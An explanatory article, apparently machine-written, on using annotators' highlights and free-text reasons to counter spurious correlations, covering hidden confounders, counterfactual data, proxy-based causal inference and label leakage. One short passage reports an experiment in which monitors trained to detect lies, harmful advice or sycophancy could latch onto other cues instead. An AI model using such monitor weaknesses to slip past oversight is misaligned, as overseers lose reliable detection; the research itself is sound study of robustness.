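# Using annotators' reasons to counter spurious correlations in training data

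## Spurious correlations, hidden causes and annotators' reasons

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Developers usually build one by having people, called annotators, label examples and then fitting a model that predicts those labels from the inputs. The model learns to use whatever in the input correlates with the label. This includes features the annotators had in mind, but also some that correlate with the label only by an accident of where the data came from and stop being predictive when the data come from somewhere else. One remedy is to ask annotators for the reasons behind their labels and to use those reasons in training.

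### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

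Pneumonia labels were far more common at one training hospital, Mount Sinai (34.2% of images), than at the other, the NIH (1.2%). Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. Technicians at different hospitals put different metal tokens in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital even without the tokens. The pneumonia model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so a good part of that 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart.

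The Indiana figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 39 pneumonia cases and models trained on a single hospital did no better there (0.756 and 0.725). It mainly shows that the score at the training hospitals overstated how well the model would do elsewhere. In a more informative experiment, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The error bars on the two Indiana scores overlap, but all four unbalanced training sets raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

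The network came out of standard training (the textbooks' "empirical risk minimisation"), which means choosing the model that minimises average loss on the data as collected:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}}[\ell((x,y);\theta)]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model can lower this loss by relying on either a shadow on the lung or a metal token in the corner. The Indiana images are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data from a different distribution than the training data.

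The hospital is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. It influences both how the image looks and how often the label is "pneumonia". "Hospital" is shorthand for several things here. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel, and the Mount Sinai labels also included possible pneumonia more liberally. The resulting link between token and disease is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that does not hold when the circumstances that produced it change.

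Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each image came from, so they could balance the data. Often, though, nobody has recorded the common cause. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. Obesity is a useful sign in the general population, but smokers tend to be thinner and to have more heart disease, so the model may do badly in a rehabilitation clinic full of former smokers. If the data don't record smoking, it is an unmeasured variable that affects the relation between input and label, and nobody can reweight the patients by it. The chance of disease at a given weight is different in the clinic, so this is more than a covariate shift, in which the inputs (here, patients' weights) change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input stays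 fixed.

### Two accounts of "spurious"

Standard training does not define which patterns are spurious, and researchers have tried to supply a definition in two ways. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) define an association as spurious when it is due to confounding rather than a direct or indirect causal path. They test for this by changing the feature and checking whether the label still applies. In their film reviews, the word "horror" went with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones, and linear models gave both words heavy weight, even though a reviewer can swap one genre for the other without changing the verdict.

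The other account is based only on frequencies. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that any single word whose presence shifts the odds of a label is spuriously correlated with it, because context can always reverse what a word contributes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares the two accounts in a toy language and shows that a correlation can be spurious under either account but not the other.

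Every sentence in the toy language has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza / was not / too greasy". Only the verb phrase and the adjective phrase determine the sentiment. Suppose the writers like pizza and dislike sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each, and the two opposite pairings with probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each. If the words always match the intended topic and sentiment, the chance that a pizza sentence is positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 80% when $\alpha = 0.6$. "Pizza" therefore helps predict the label, even though swapping it for "sushi" never changes the label. For writers with the opposite tastes, $\alpha = -0.6$, and predicting that a pizza sentence is positive would be wrong 80% of the time.

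With negation, a word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half of the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative sentences say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" then appears equally often under both labels, so it carries no information on its own, but changing it to "disappointing" flips the label every time. Real text is never this balanced, so "delicious" will almost always correlate with praise, which makes it as suspect as "pizza" on the frequency account. A developer who removed every such correlation would therefore remove real evidence of the label along with accidental patterns.

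Eisenstein concludes that the correlations to go after are informative ones to which the label is invariant, and that data alone can't pick them out. Somebody has to know that the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on who acted in it. That is the opening for annotators. (Neither account settles everything, as he notes. One might want a model to attach sentiment to "delicious" and not to "wasn't", and both accounts treat the two alike.)

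### Language models still learn the wrong cue

Large-scale pretraining has not eliminated the problem. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, to tell code from prose, using training data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language.

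They ran the same contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, training on each pair in both possible alignments. A single "strength" number per feature, much like a chess rating, predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs left out of the fit. Language and odd spelling ranked near the top, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy ranked near the bottom, so a monitor trained to catch lies could easily learn to detect something else. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it. Adding examples of a third combination of the two features, labelled by the intended one, corrected the model's behaviour on the remaining combination in 69% of cases, but mostly failed where the gap in strength was large.

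The experiment was designed with perfect correlations, which rarely occur in real data. An AI system did much of the work, and the human in charge estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is right.

### Causal graphs and counterfactual examples

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each possible direct influence as an arrow. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that an arrow from A to B means that A may cause B, while a missing arrow makes the stronger assumption that A does not cause B. A mechanical procedure called d-separation uses the arrows to determine which variables become independent once others are known. For the film reviews, let $x_1$ be the reviewer's evaluative words, $x_2$ the word "horror", $y$ the label, and $z$ a hidden factor, such as low budgets, that links genre to quality. Arrows run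 from $z$ to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and from $x_1$ to $y$, but not from $x_2$ to $y$.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use this graph to examine when a model would rely on $x_2$. If $x_1$ is measured exactly, a linear regression gives $x_2$ no weight, because "horror" adds no information about the label once the evaluative words are known. If $x_1$ is measured with error, some of the weight shifts to $x_2$. With every coefficient and variance in their formula set to 1, including the error's variance, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ change from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.2. As the error grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. Review text has no measurement error, but a network that has learned imperfect features from limited data arguably has the same problem. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues call this analysis speculative.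 It also assumes that the words cause the label. If the writer's sentiment causes the words instead, the regression gives "horror" some weight even without error.

A counterfactual example is a version of a training example altered in only one chosen respect. For instance, a negative review might call a horror film "thoroughly mind numbing". A label-flipping edit changes the words that justify the label, so the film becomes "thoroughly captivating" and the review positive, while the word "horror" stays. With both versions in the training set, "horror" occurs once under each label and no longer predicts either. A label-preserving edit instead turns the horror film into a romance and keeps the review negative.

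Such examples also serve as tests. Kaushik and colleagues found in 2019 that a linear classifier trained on about 1,700 reviews got 80.0% of ordinary reviews right but only 51.0% of those edited to flip the label, which is about chance. BERT, a pretrained language model, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But good edits can be hard to write. Feder and colleagues ask how anyone would turn a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, and warn that an editor who avoids one shortcut may introduce another.

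### Highlights and additional reasons

A rationale is an annotator's reason for a label, given by marking words of the input or writing free text. Two kinds matter here, and they concern different parts of the graph.

A highlight marks the words in the input that justify the label: "mind numbing", but not "horror". It points at $x_1$.

An additional reason is free text that refers to $z$, by naming something the input doesn't record that would explain its label. Srivastava and colleagues collected such reasons from crowdworkers, and one task used records of police stops in New York. In one record, the police stopped but did not arrest a black man who had been reported as suspicious. One worker wrote "because the person reporting him was racist", which is not information that any field in the record holds.

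During training, the developer uses highlights to identify what the model should rely on, and additional reasons to identify what may change. The model can use the highlighted kind of evidence at test time because it will also be present in new inputs. It never receives the additional reasons as input, because at test time there is no label to explain, and a guess at the hidden cause from the input alone would add no information. Instead, the developer uses these reasons to work out which other populations the model might be used on, such as one in which far more patients smoke, and trains it to keep its errors low there as well. This can work if the label's probability, given both the input and the hidden variable, stays the same.

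Mixing up the two would do harm. Suppose an annotator explains a pneumonia label with "this hospital admits the sickest patients". A developer who treated this as something the model should rely on would train it to use traces of the hospital in the image, which is the fault that needed fixing.

Free text doesn't guarantee an additional reason, either. According to another police record, the man appeared to be involved in drug activity. The worker explained his arrest with "he was involved with drug dealing", which is closer to a highlight written as a sentence and reveals little about any hidden cause.

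### The argument in four premises

The case for collecting reasons rests on four claims, each of which could fail while the others hold.

1. The harmful shift runs through an unrecorded variable. Not every shift does. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, and there the word bears directly on the label, with no confounder behind the change.

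2. Annotators' reasons carry information about that variable. People can only name what they notice or can guess. At Mount Sinai the emergency department's scanner stored its images with the colours inverted, and Zech and colleagues found this out only when they went through the images by hand, after their network had already learned to tell the departments apart.

3. The reasons can break the spurious correlation without destroying valid cues. "Pizza" has to lose its weight and "delicious" has to keep it.

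4. The resulting classifier beats standard training on out-of-distribution data at equal cost. Reasons are slow to collect. The crowdworkers who rewrote film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues needed about five minutes for each one, time that could have gone into labelling new reviews.

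## When a written reason can stand in for an unmeasured variable

To protect a classifier against changes in something nobody recorded, a developer has to assume that something else stays the same. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the label depends on the input $x$ and the unmeasured variable $c$ in the same way in training and in use:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x, c)$$

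(Here $c$ plays the part that $z$ played in the film-review graph.) The probability of the label given the input alone is an average over the values of $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The stability condition keeps the first factor the same across populations, but the second can differ, and $p(y \mid x)$ then differs too.

### A clinic full of smokers

Take an invented example, in which a classifier predicts heart disease from obesity and nobody has recorded smoking.

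| | Risk for non-smokers | Risk for smokers | Smokers in training data | Risk in training data | Smokers in clinic | Risk in clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.33 | 30% | 0.39 |
| Not obese | 0.10 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.55 |

For example, the training risk for patients who are not obese is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. Obese patients are at higher risk than other patients in the training data but at lower risk in the clinic. A classifier fitted to the training data would therefore rank the clinic's patients in the wrong order, even though smoking and obesity carry the same risks in both places.

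Under the stability condition, the risk lies between 0.30 and 0.60 for obese patients and between 0.10 and 0.60 for the others, whatever the mix of smokers. Without the condition, the risk in the clinic could be anything, and the training data would not help predict it. But even with the condition, a classifier that receives only the patient's weight can't be right in both populations, because the correct risk for a non-obese patient is 0.20 in one and 0.55 in the other. At best, a developer can find a compromise that does tolerably in each.

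### Which variables are enough

Let $s$ indicate whether a patient is in the training or test data (Srivastava and colleagues call it $z$). The stability condition holds if $s$ carries no further information about $y$ once $x$ and $c$ are known. Their Proposition 1 lets us check this on a causal graph, since a set of variables $c$ satisfies the condition whenever $x$ and $c$ together d-separate $s$ from $y$.

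We check for d-separation by tracing every path between $s$ and $y$, ignoring the arrows' direction. Knowing a variable on a path normally blocks that path. For example, if smokers are more likely to enter the clinic and to have heart disease, then admission predicts heart disease through smoking, but not for a doctor who knows which patients smoke.

By contrast, a variable with two arrows pointing into it along the path blocks the path unless its value, or the value of one of its effects, is known. Suppose smoking makes people thinner and desk work makes them heavier. Among thin people, desk workers are then more likely than others to smoke, even if smoking and desk work are unrelated in the whole population. A clinic that recruits from offices would therefore have a higher share of smokers than usual among its thin patients, even if it didn't select for smoking. Knowing who smokes blocks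 this path as well. If $x$ and $c$ block every path, they d-separate $s$ from $y$.

No choice of $c$ helps if the disease itself affects admission to the clinic. Suppose the clinic is three times as likely to admit people with heart disease as people without it. The risk for thin non-smokers then rises from 0.10 in the population to 0.25 in the clinic. Because the arrow runs directly from disease to admission, the path has no intermediate variable to condition on.

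Srivastava and colleagues introduce the proposition as necessary and sufficient, but the graph alone only makes it sufficient, because two open paths could happen to cancel exactly and leave the label's probability stable. More important in practice, the proposition can only be used to check a proposed $c$, so someone has to know enough about patients and clinics to draw the graph, or at least to name smoking as a candidate.

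### Why a sample will do

The training data already contain $x$ and $y$. If someone can draw $c$ from its correct distribution given both, the data gain a third column with the right joint distribution:

$$p(x, c, y) = p(x, y)\, p(c \mid x, y)$$

This is enough for training, even though the value drawn for a particular patient can be wrong. In the invented example, 1,000 thin training patients include 200 with heart disease, 120 of whom smoke, and 800 without it, 80 of whom smoke. An annotator doesn't know who smokes, but she knows roughly how common smoking is in each group. She writes "probably a smoker" on the files of a random 60% of the patients with heart disease and a random 10% of the others.

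That gives her 200 supposed smokers, of whom 120 have heart disease, a rate of 0.60. Among her 800 supposed non-smokers, 80 have it, a rate of 0.10. Both rates are correct, although only about 80 of the 200 supposed smokers really smoke. The developer can now count the supposed smokers more heavily and see how the classifier's errors change in a population like the clinic's. The classifier's only input is the patient's body weight, so it doesn't require the patient's smoking status.

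All of this depends on the annotator having read the label. Suppose she sees only that the patients are thin and assigns smoking to a random 20% of them. Then supposed smokers and supposed non-smokers both have heart disease at a rate of 0.20, and changing the mix changes nothing. In a simulated diagnosis task, Srivastava and colleagues found that values of $c$ drawn without the label failed to make the model more robust. Guesses made at test time, with no label to go on, have the same flaw. (If the clinic can simply ask its patients whether they smoke, the better remedy is to start recording it.)

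However, the annotator has to get the proportions right, and her mistakes can't be corrected using $x$ and $y$. The careful annotator and the one who assigned smoking at random both produce data that match the recorded weights and diagnoses perfectly. Any information the new column adds therefore comes from what the annotator knows about the world.

Annotators may also give the most likely reason every time instead of sampling reasons in proportion to their probability. Smoking is likely for a thin patient with heart disease (60%) and unlikely for one without (10%). An annotator who always picks the more likely option will mark all 200 patients in the first group as smokers and none in the second, so the "smoking" annotation will only repeat the label.

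*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar difficulty when a language model takes the annotator's place. To estimate treatment effects, its system, ProCI, prompts the model to name a hidden confounder and then fill in each person's value from their recorded traits, treatment and outcome. When asked for values directly, the model tended to give many people similar or identical ones. ProCI therefore has the model choose a probability distribution for each person and draws the value from it, which is close to sampling $c$ given $x$ and $y$.

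ProCI then tests whether adjusting for the named confounder is enough to remove the confounding. But the test uses the same model's predictions of how each person would have fared under the other treatment, so it could miss an error in the model.

### What proxies can identify

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects have worked on hidden confounders for much longer, often using proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about the hidden one. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the CD4 count, a blood measurement that doctors used in deciding when to start HIV treatment. The count is a noisy snapshot of the patient's immune system, whose actual state affects how the disease progresses.

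Treating the proxy as if it were the confounder generally reduces the bias when the confounder has two values, but can't remove it, as Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) explain in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. Removing the bias requires knowing how noisy the proxy is, which is impossible to estimate from one proxy alone because its variation mixes signal and noise. Adding a second proxy with unrelated noise solves this, since the two then agree only to the extent that both reflect the confounder.

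Miao and colleagues derive a formula for two such proxies, $W$ and $Z$, when every variable falls into categories and the proxies have as many categories as the confounder:

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = r_x\, M_x^{-1}\, w$$

The left side is the probability of outcome $y$ if someone sets the treatment to $x$. On the right, the row $r_x$ gives the probability of $y$ for each value of $Z$ among people who received treatment $x$. The matrix $M_x$ gives the probability of each value of $W$ for each value of $Z$ among the same people. The column $w$ holds the overall frequencies of $W$. All three can be computed from the data without measuring the hidden confounder or knowing the proxies' error rate.

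This requires strong assumptions, which Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) set out for written records in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*. Among patients with the same confounder value and the same recorded traits, $W$ and $Z$ must be independent of each other, $W$ must be independent of the treatment, and $Z$ must be independent of the outcome once the treatment is also known. Both proxies must also vary enough with the confounder, a requirement known as completeness. Nobody can test the independence conditions directly, because that would require measuring the confounder.

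Additional reasons fail these conditions largely because of how they are collected. Chen and colleagues prove that two proxies inferred from text that includes information from after the treatment violate the conditions on treatment, outcome or both. An annotator writes the reason after reading the label, so the reason depends directly on the label. They also prove that two proxies inferred from the same text aren't independent of each other, which is a problem when two annotators explain the same record. Their remedy is to use two separate documents from before the treatment, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report. This doesn't work for additional reasons, because the annotator has to read the label for the reasons to be informative.

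Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, show that one proxy can identify a causal effect if the analyst knows its error mechanism, meaning how the proxy is distributed for each value of the confounder. The proxy must have at least as many dimensions (or categories) as the confounder, and must be independent of treatment and outcome given the confounder. It must also distinguish between the confounder's values. For example, a proxy that reflects only the square of a confounder loses the confounder's sign, which more data cannot recover. If the proxy is a free-text reason, the analyst would have to know how often annotators reading a smoker's file write "he smokes", how often they write "stress", and so on for every possible answer.

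Xu and Gretton (2023), in *Kernel Single Proxy Control for Deterministic Confounding*, don't require a known error mechanism but assume that treatment and confounder fully determine the outcome. This is plausible for their example of a chemical plant but not for heart disease, where two smokers of the same weight can have different outcomes. If the remaining noise is limited, Xu and Gretton can still bound the error. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) covers the case where only one of the two required types of proxy is available. The effect then can't be narrowed to a single value, even if the proxy is highly relevant, so the aim is to find a range of possible values.

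So a single free-text reason can't establish how much obesity contributes to heart disease, or whether a given patient smokes. UV-DRO, the training method of Srivastava and colleagues, requires neither, but it does need information about which cases might become more common together, and a reason can suggest that. A reason can also identify a variable that the developer could measure. The assumptions are weaker than those of proxy methods in that they don't require two independent proxies, but they are still substantial. Proxy methods assume a causal structure and estimate the rest from data, whereas this approach relies on annotators knowing roughly how $c$ is distributed given $x$ and $y$.

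### Proxies when the population shifts

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, brought proxies to the problem of moving a classifier from one population to another. They assume that hidden subgroups $u$ change in frequency and that everything else stays the same within each subgroup. With $p$ for the training population and $q$ for the new one, the correct prediction in the new population is

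$$q(y \mid x) \propto \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\, p(u \mid x)\, \frac{q(u)}{p(u)}$$

The last factor is the change in each subgroup's frequency, which the developer can estimate from the new population's unlabelled inputs alone. Suppose 40% of the training patients in the smoking example are obese. Then 25% of the smokers and 43% of the non-smokers are obese. If 30% of a new clinic's patients are obese and those two rates hold there too, 72% of its patients must be smokers, and the developer can work out their risks without any new diagnoses.

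This requires the inputs to be stable within each subgroup, in addition to the stability condition. The clinic in the table violates this stricter assumption, under which the odds of smoking would rise by the same factor among thin and obese patients. Between the training data and the clinic, they rise 36-fold among thin patients but less than fourfold among obese ones. If both rose 36-fold, 80% of the clinic's obese patients would smoke and the two risks would be 0.54 and 0.55, so the large reversal in the table would nearly disappear. The stability condition of Srivastava and colleagues allows both the table's clinic and this hypothetical one, so a developer can infer less from it about either.

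When the subgroups are also hidden in the training data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need two more variables in that data. One is a proxy, such as a patient's home region as a sign of income. The other is a "concept", such as a physician's summary, that carries the whole connection between input and label within a subgroup. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the subgroups, but they need the proxy in the new population as well, plus either the concept in both populations or labelled data from several training populations. If they use several training populations, they can guarantee full identification only when the hidden variable has finitely many values.

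Annotators' reasons fit neither method. Tsai and colleagues' method would require reasons for unlabelled inputs, which have no label to explain yet. The earlier method uses the proxy only in training, but the proxy must be independent of the input and label within each subgroup, and annotators have just read both when they write their reasons. Annotators' reasons can still give some protection to a developer who has no data from the next clinic, although this means guarding against populations that may never appear.

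### When the reason misses

Several variables usually change at once. If the clinic's patients are also older, and age raises the risk of heart disease at every weight, then 0.60 is no longer the right figure for smokers there. Naming only smoking leaves the path through age open, so $c$ has to include both. Free text helps because nobody needs to list the candidates in advance, and different annotators can name different ones. But if one annotator mentions smoking and another mentions age, we learn little from their answers about how often the two go together. ProCI adds confounders one at a time because asking for several at once often produced overlapping ones.

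An annotator may also name a plausible but wrong cause, which is a serious problem in proxy methods. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that invalid proxies generally bias the estimate, and that analysts often judge validity by domain knowledge that can be subjective and unreliable.

When reasons are sampled, the damage from a wrong reason depends on which files get it. Suppose the annotator blames family history on the same 60% and 10% of the thin patients' files. Only the wording of the new column changes, so it guards against the same shifts. The error bound that Srivastava and colleagues prove also doesn't depend on what the reasons are called, as long as a smooth function links the stated reasons to the true variable. If she instead blames a sugary diet, mostly for obese patients, training will prepare the classifier for a change among obese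 patients but not among thin patients, where the clinic differs most.

A reason that restates the label is worse, partly because it satisfies the stability condition. If $c$ is another name for heart disease, then $p(y \mid x, c)$ is 0 or 1 in every population, so the condition holds perfectly. But letting $c$ shift then means letting the labels shift in any way. The worst-case population would consist of the patients the classifier gets wrong, and training for it would teach the classifier nothing about smoking. ProCI's illustration comes close to this. The model infers patients' incomes partly from whether they recovered, and the three incomes shown match the three recovery outcomes exactly.

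The police-stop data can be used to check how far this happens with human annotators. Srivastava and colleagues treated the location of the stop as the unmeasured variable and trained a simple classifier to predict it. The recorded features alone gave 61.3% accuracy. Adding the words of the workers' reasons raised this to 64.8%, which they take as confirmation that the reasons carry information about location. But adding the arrest label instead of the reasons gave 65.9%. The workers knew the label when they wrote their reasons, so traces of it in their wording could account for the entire gain. A classifier given the features, label and reasons together would help settle this, but Srivastava and colleagues don't report one.

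There is some indirect evidence, though, that the workers' reasons in the police-stop task contained something besides the outcome of the stop. If the reasons only copied the label, training against shifts in them should work about as well as training against arbitrary shifts in inputs and labels. But training against arbitrary shifts did no better than standard training, while training with the reasons gave a small improvement. The comparison isn't clean, because the two procedures also differ in how they smooth over similar cases.

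## What annotators' reasons contain and leave out

Researchers can't compare annotators' reasons with a variable that wasn't recorded, so they have instead tested whether the words annotators mark are enough to support the label, how much annotators agree in their reasons, and whether a reason adds anything to the label it explains. Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on the second premise, that reasons carry information about the unmeasured variable.

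### Are the marked words enough?

A highlight is sufficient if the marked words alone support the label. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested highlights from three existing datasets on BERT. They deleted the words outside each highlight and measured how often the model still predicted the right label. In MultiRC, the task is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. In FEVER, it is to judge whether a Wikipedia excerpt supports or refutes a claim. In E-SNLI, it is to judge whether one short text makes another definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

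| Accuracy (%) | Full text | Highlights only | Trained to copy highlights | Best modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, BERT did better with only the annotators' highlights than with the full passage, so the annotators had evidently left out distracting text. The highlights average 52 of a passage's 336 tokens. On FEVER, using only the highlights made little difference.

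The drop on E-SNLI is hard to interpret because BERT had been trained only on whole texts, not fragments. When Carton and colleagues trained it on highlighted fragments as well, its accuracy on E-SNLI highlights rose to nearly 100%. They suspect that this figure is too high. E-SNLI's annotators had received different instructions depending on the label they chose, so a model could learn to infer the label from the way they marked the text. The true figure probably lies between the two results.

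The MultiRC average also doesn't show that highlights made some answers worse. BERT got 26% of the examples wrong from the highlights alone, and it would have got 27% of those right from the full text. Reading only the highlights therefore changed the answer from right to wrong on about 7% of all examples, while changing it from wrong to right on about 13%. Annotators do leave out relevant information. For the FEVER claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the highlight omitted the sentence about its actual owner, Wanda Group.

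Missing words harm highlights more than irrelevant words do. When Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the MultiRC highlights, the highlights kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words hurt much less. On the other two datasets, highlights had to keep more than 90% of their words to be of any use.

This affects how a developer should train on highlights. The usual design has one network that predicts the highlight and another that predicts the label from it. Training the first network simply to copy the annotators left accuracy below plain BERT on two of the three datasets. Carton and colleagues then tried penalising missed words more than extra ones, selecting whole sentences, and tagging the important words instead of hiding the rest. The best combinations beat plain BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC,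 1.3 on FEVER and a statistically insignificant 0.4 on E-SNLI. (These are the best of 72 variants, or 36 for E-SNLI, which may flatter them a little.)

They also tried to filter out bad highlights by ignoring those from which BERT predicted the wrong label. This had no effect or made the results worse, possibly because it left less data to learn from. All of these gains were measured on ordinary test data, not out-of-distribution data.

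### One label, several reasons

People who agree on a label may still point to different evidence for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 annotators, divided equally into six groups by age (two bands) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Each annotator labelled about ten items, either reviews to classify by sentiment or commonsense questions, and marked the words that supported each choice. The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 items where all six groups had chosen the same label. They measured overlap with token-level F1, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same words and 0 when they mark no words in common.

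White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar in both sentiment datasets, but not for the commonsense questions. Some of these differences may be variation between individuals, since each group contributed only one annotator per item.

Jakobsen and colleagues also trained 16 language models of the BERT generation on the same tasks and used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. On the sentiment tasks, the words the models relied on generally matched older annotators' highlights better than younger annotators'. But the match was poor for every group. With one of the two attribution methods, F1 averaged 0.29, and the average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was only 0.054. A model could also predict a group's labels well without matching its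 highlights, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the mismatch.

Free-text reasons vary in a similar way. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied two collections of entailment judgements in which annotators explained their own labels. One has 500 items, all labelled by the same four people. The other, introduced in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), has 122 items, each labelled by at least ten crowdworkers who were told to add new information and not simply repeat the sentences. A trained annotator sorted all the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, including "absence of mention" (the first text doesn't address the point) and "inferential knowledge" (the annotator drew on background knowledge).

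Hong and colleagues then measured how much four annotators in each collection overlapped in the kind of reasoning they used, with 1 meaning complete overlap. When all four gave the same label, the overlap was 0.76 in the larger collection and 0.62 in the smaller one. When their labels were spread over all three options, it was still 0.50 and 0.54. Agreement on the label is therefore a weak sign of agreement on the reason, especially in the smaller collection. In one case, two annotators gave the same reason, that the first text didn't mention the point, but one chose "neutral" and the other chose "contradiction". They seem to have read the evidence the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean.

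Some of the variation comes from annotators' stable habits. In the smaller collection, one annotator used inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others used it in 20% and 16%, although all three explained the same items.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same annotators judge the same items from two kinds of evidence. They used 225 entailment items whose first text was a photo caption. Five people from a pool of 21 judged each item from the caption and later from the photo, giving a label, a short reason and a confidence score each time. For the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement shifted, Riedler and colleagues compared each person's two reasons, for a total of 850 pairs.

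| | Same reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were unclear. The reason changed in 40% of the pairs whose label stayed the same. One annotator chose "contradiction" from the caption because a girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and chose it again from the photo because her parents weren't in it. In 14 pairs, the label changed but the reason did not. In one of these, the annotator could not tell either time whether a scene was in Colorado, but switched from "neutral" to "contradiction".

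This is fairly good evidence for part of the second premise. The basis for a judgement had changed, and the change appeared in the reasons but not in the labels. However, the annotators could see both the caption and the photo, whereas an additional reason has to name something the annotator cannot see at all, which is much harder. The 40% comes only from items where the disagreement had shifted, so the figure may be lower on other items.

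### Reasons that only repeat the label

A reason can also simply restate or paraphrase the label, a problem called label leakage. Anyone could recover the label from such a reason without learning why it applies. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, "The answer is True" only leaks the label, while a useful reason states that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses.

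Leakage is awkward to measure because the obvious test rewards it. If a developer scores reasons by how much they help a model predict the label, restating the label gets nearly full marks. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, propose a method that tries to discount the leaked part. It has three steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to guess the label from the reason alone, and flag the words it depends on most. A model this weak can hardly follow an argument, so it will mostly pick up giveaways.
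2. Have a second model rewrite the flagged words once for each possible label, while keeping the correct label attached. "The answer is True" and "The answer is False" then both occur with the label "True".
3. Train an evaluation model on all these versions, with a penalty unless the same predictor works best on every version. The flagged words no longer help it.

The score is the average gain in log-probability for the correct label $y$ when the evaluation model $\Phi$ sees the reason $r$ as well as the question $x$, compared with a model $\Theta$ that sees only the question:

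$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Jiang and colleagues tried this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that come with lists of relevant facts written by people.

| Reason | Score without the three steps | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer rewritten as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
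| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 100% would earn the maximum score, 0.693. The naive test gives almost that much to a reason that only states the answer. RORA scores that reason near zero, and it scores the facts about the same with or without the answer attached.

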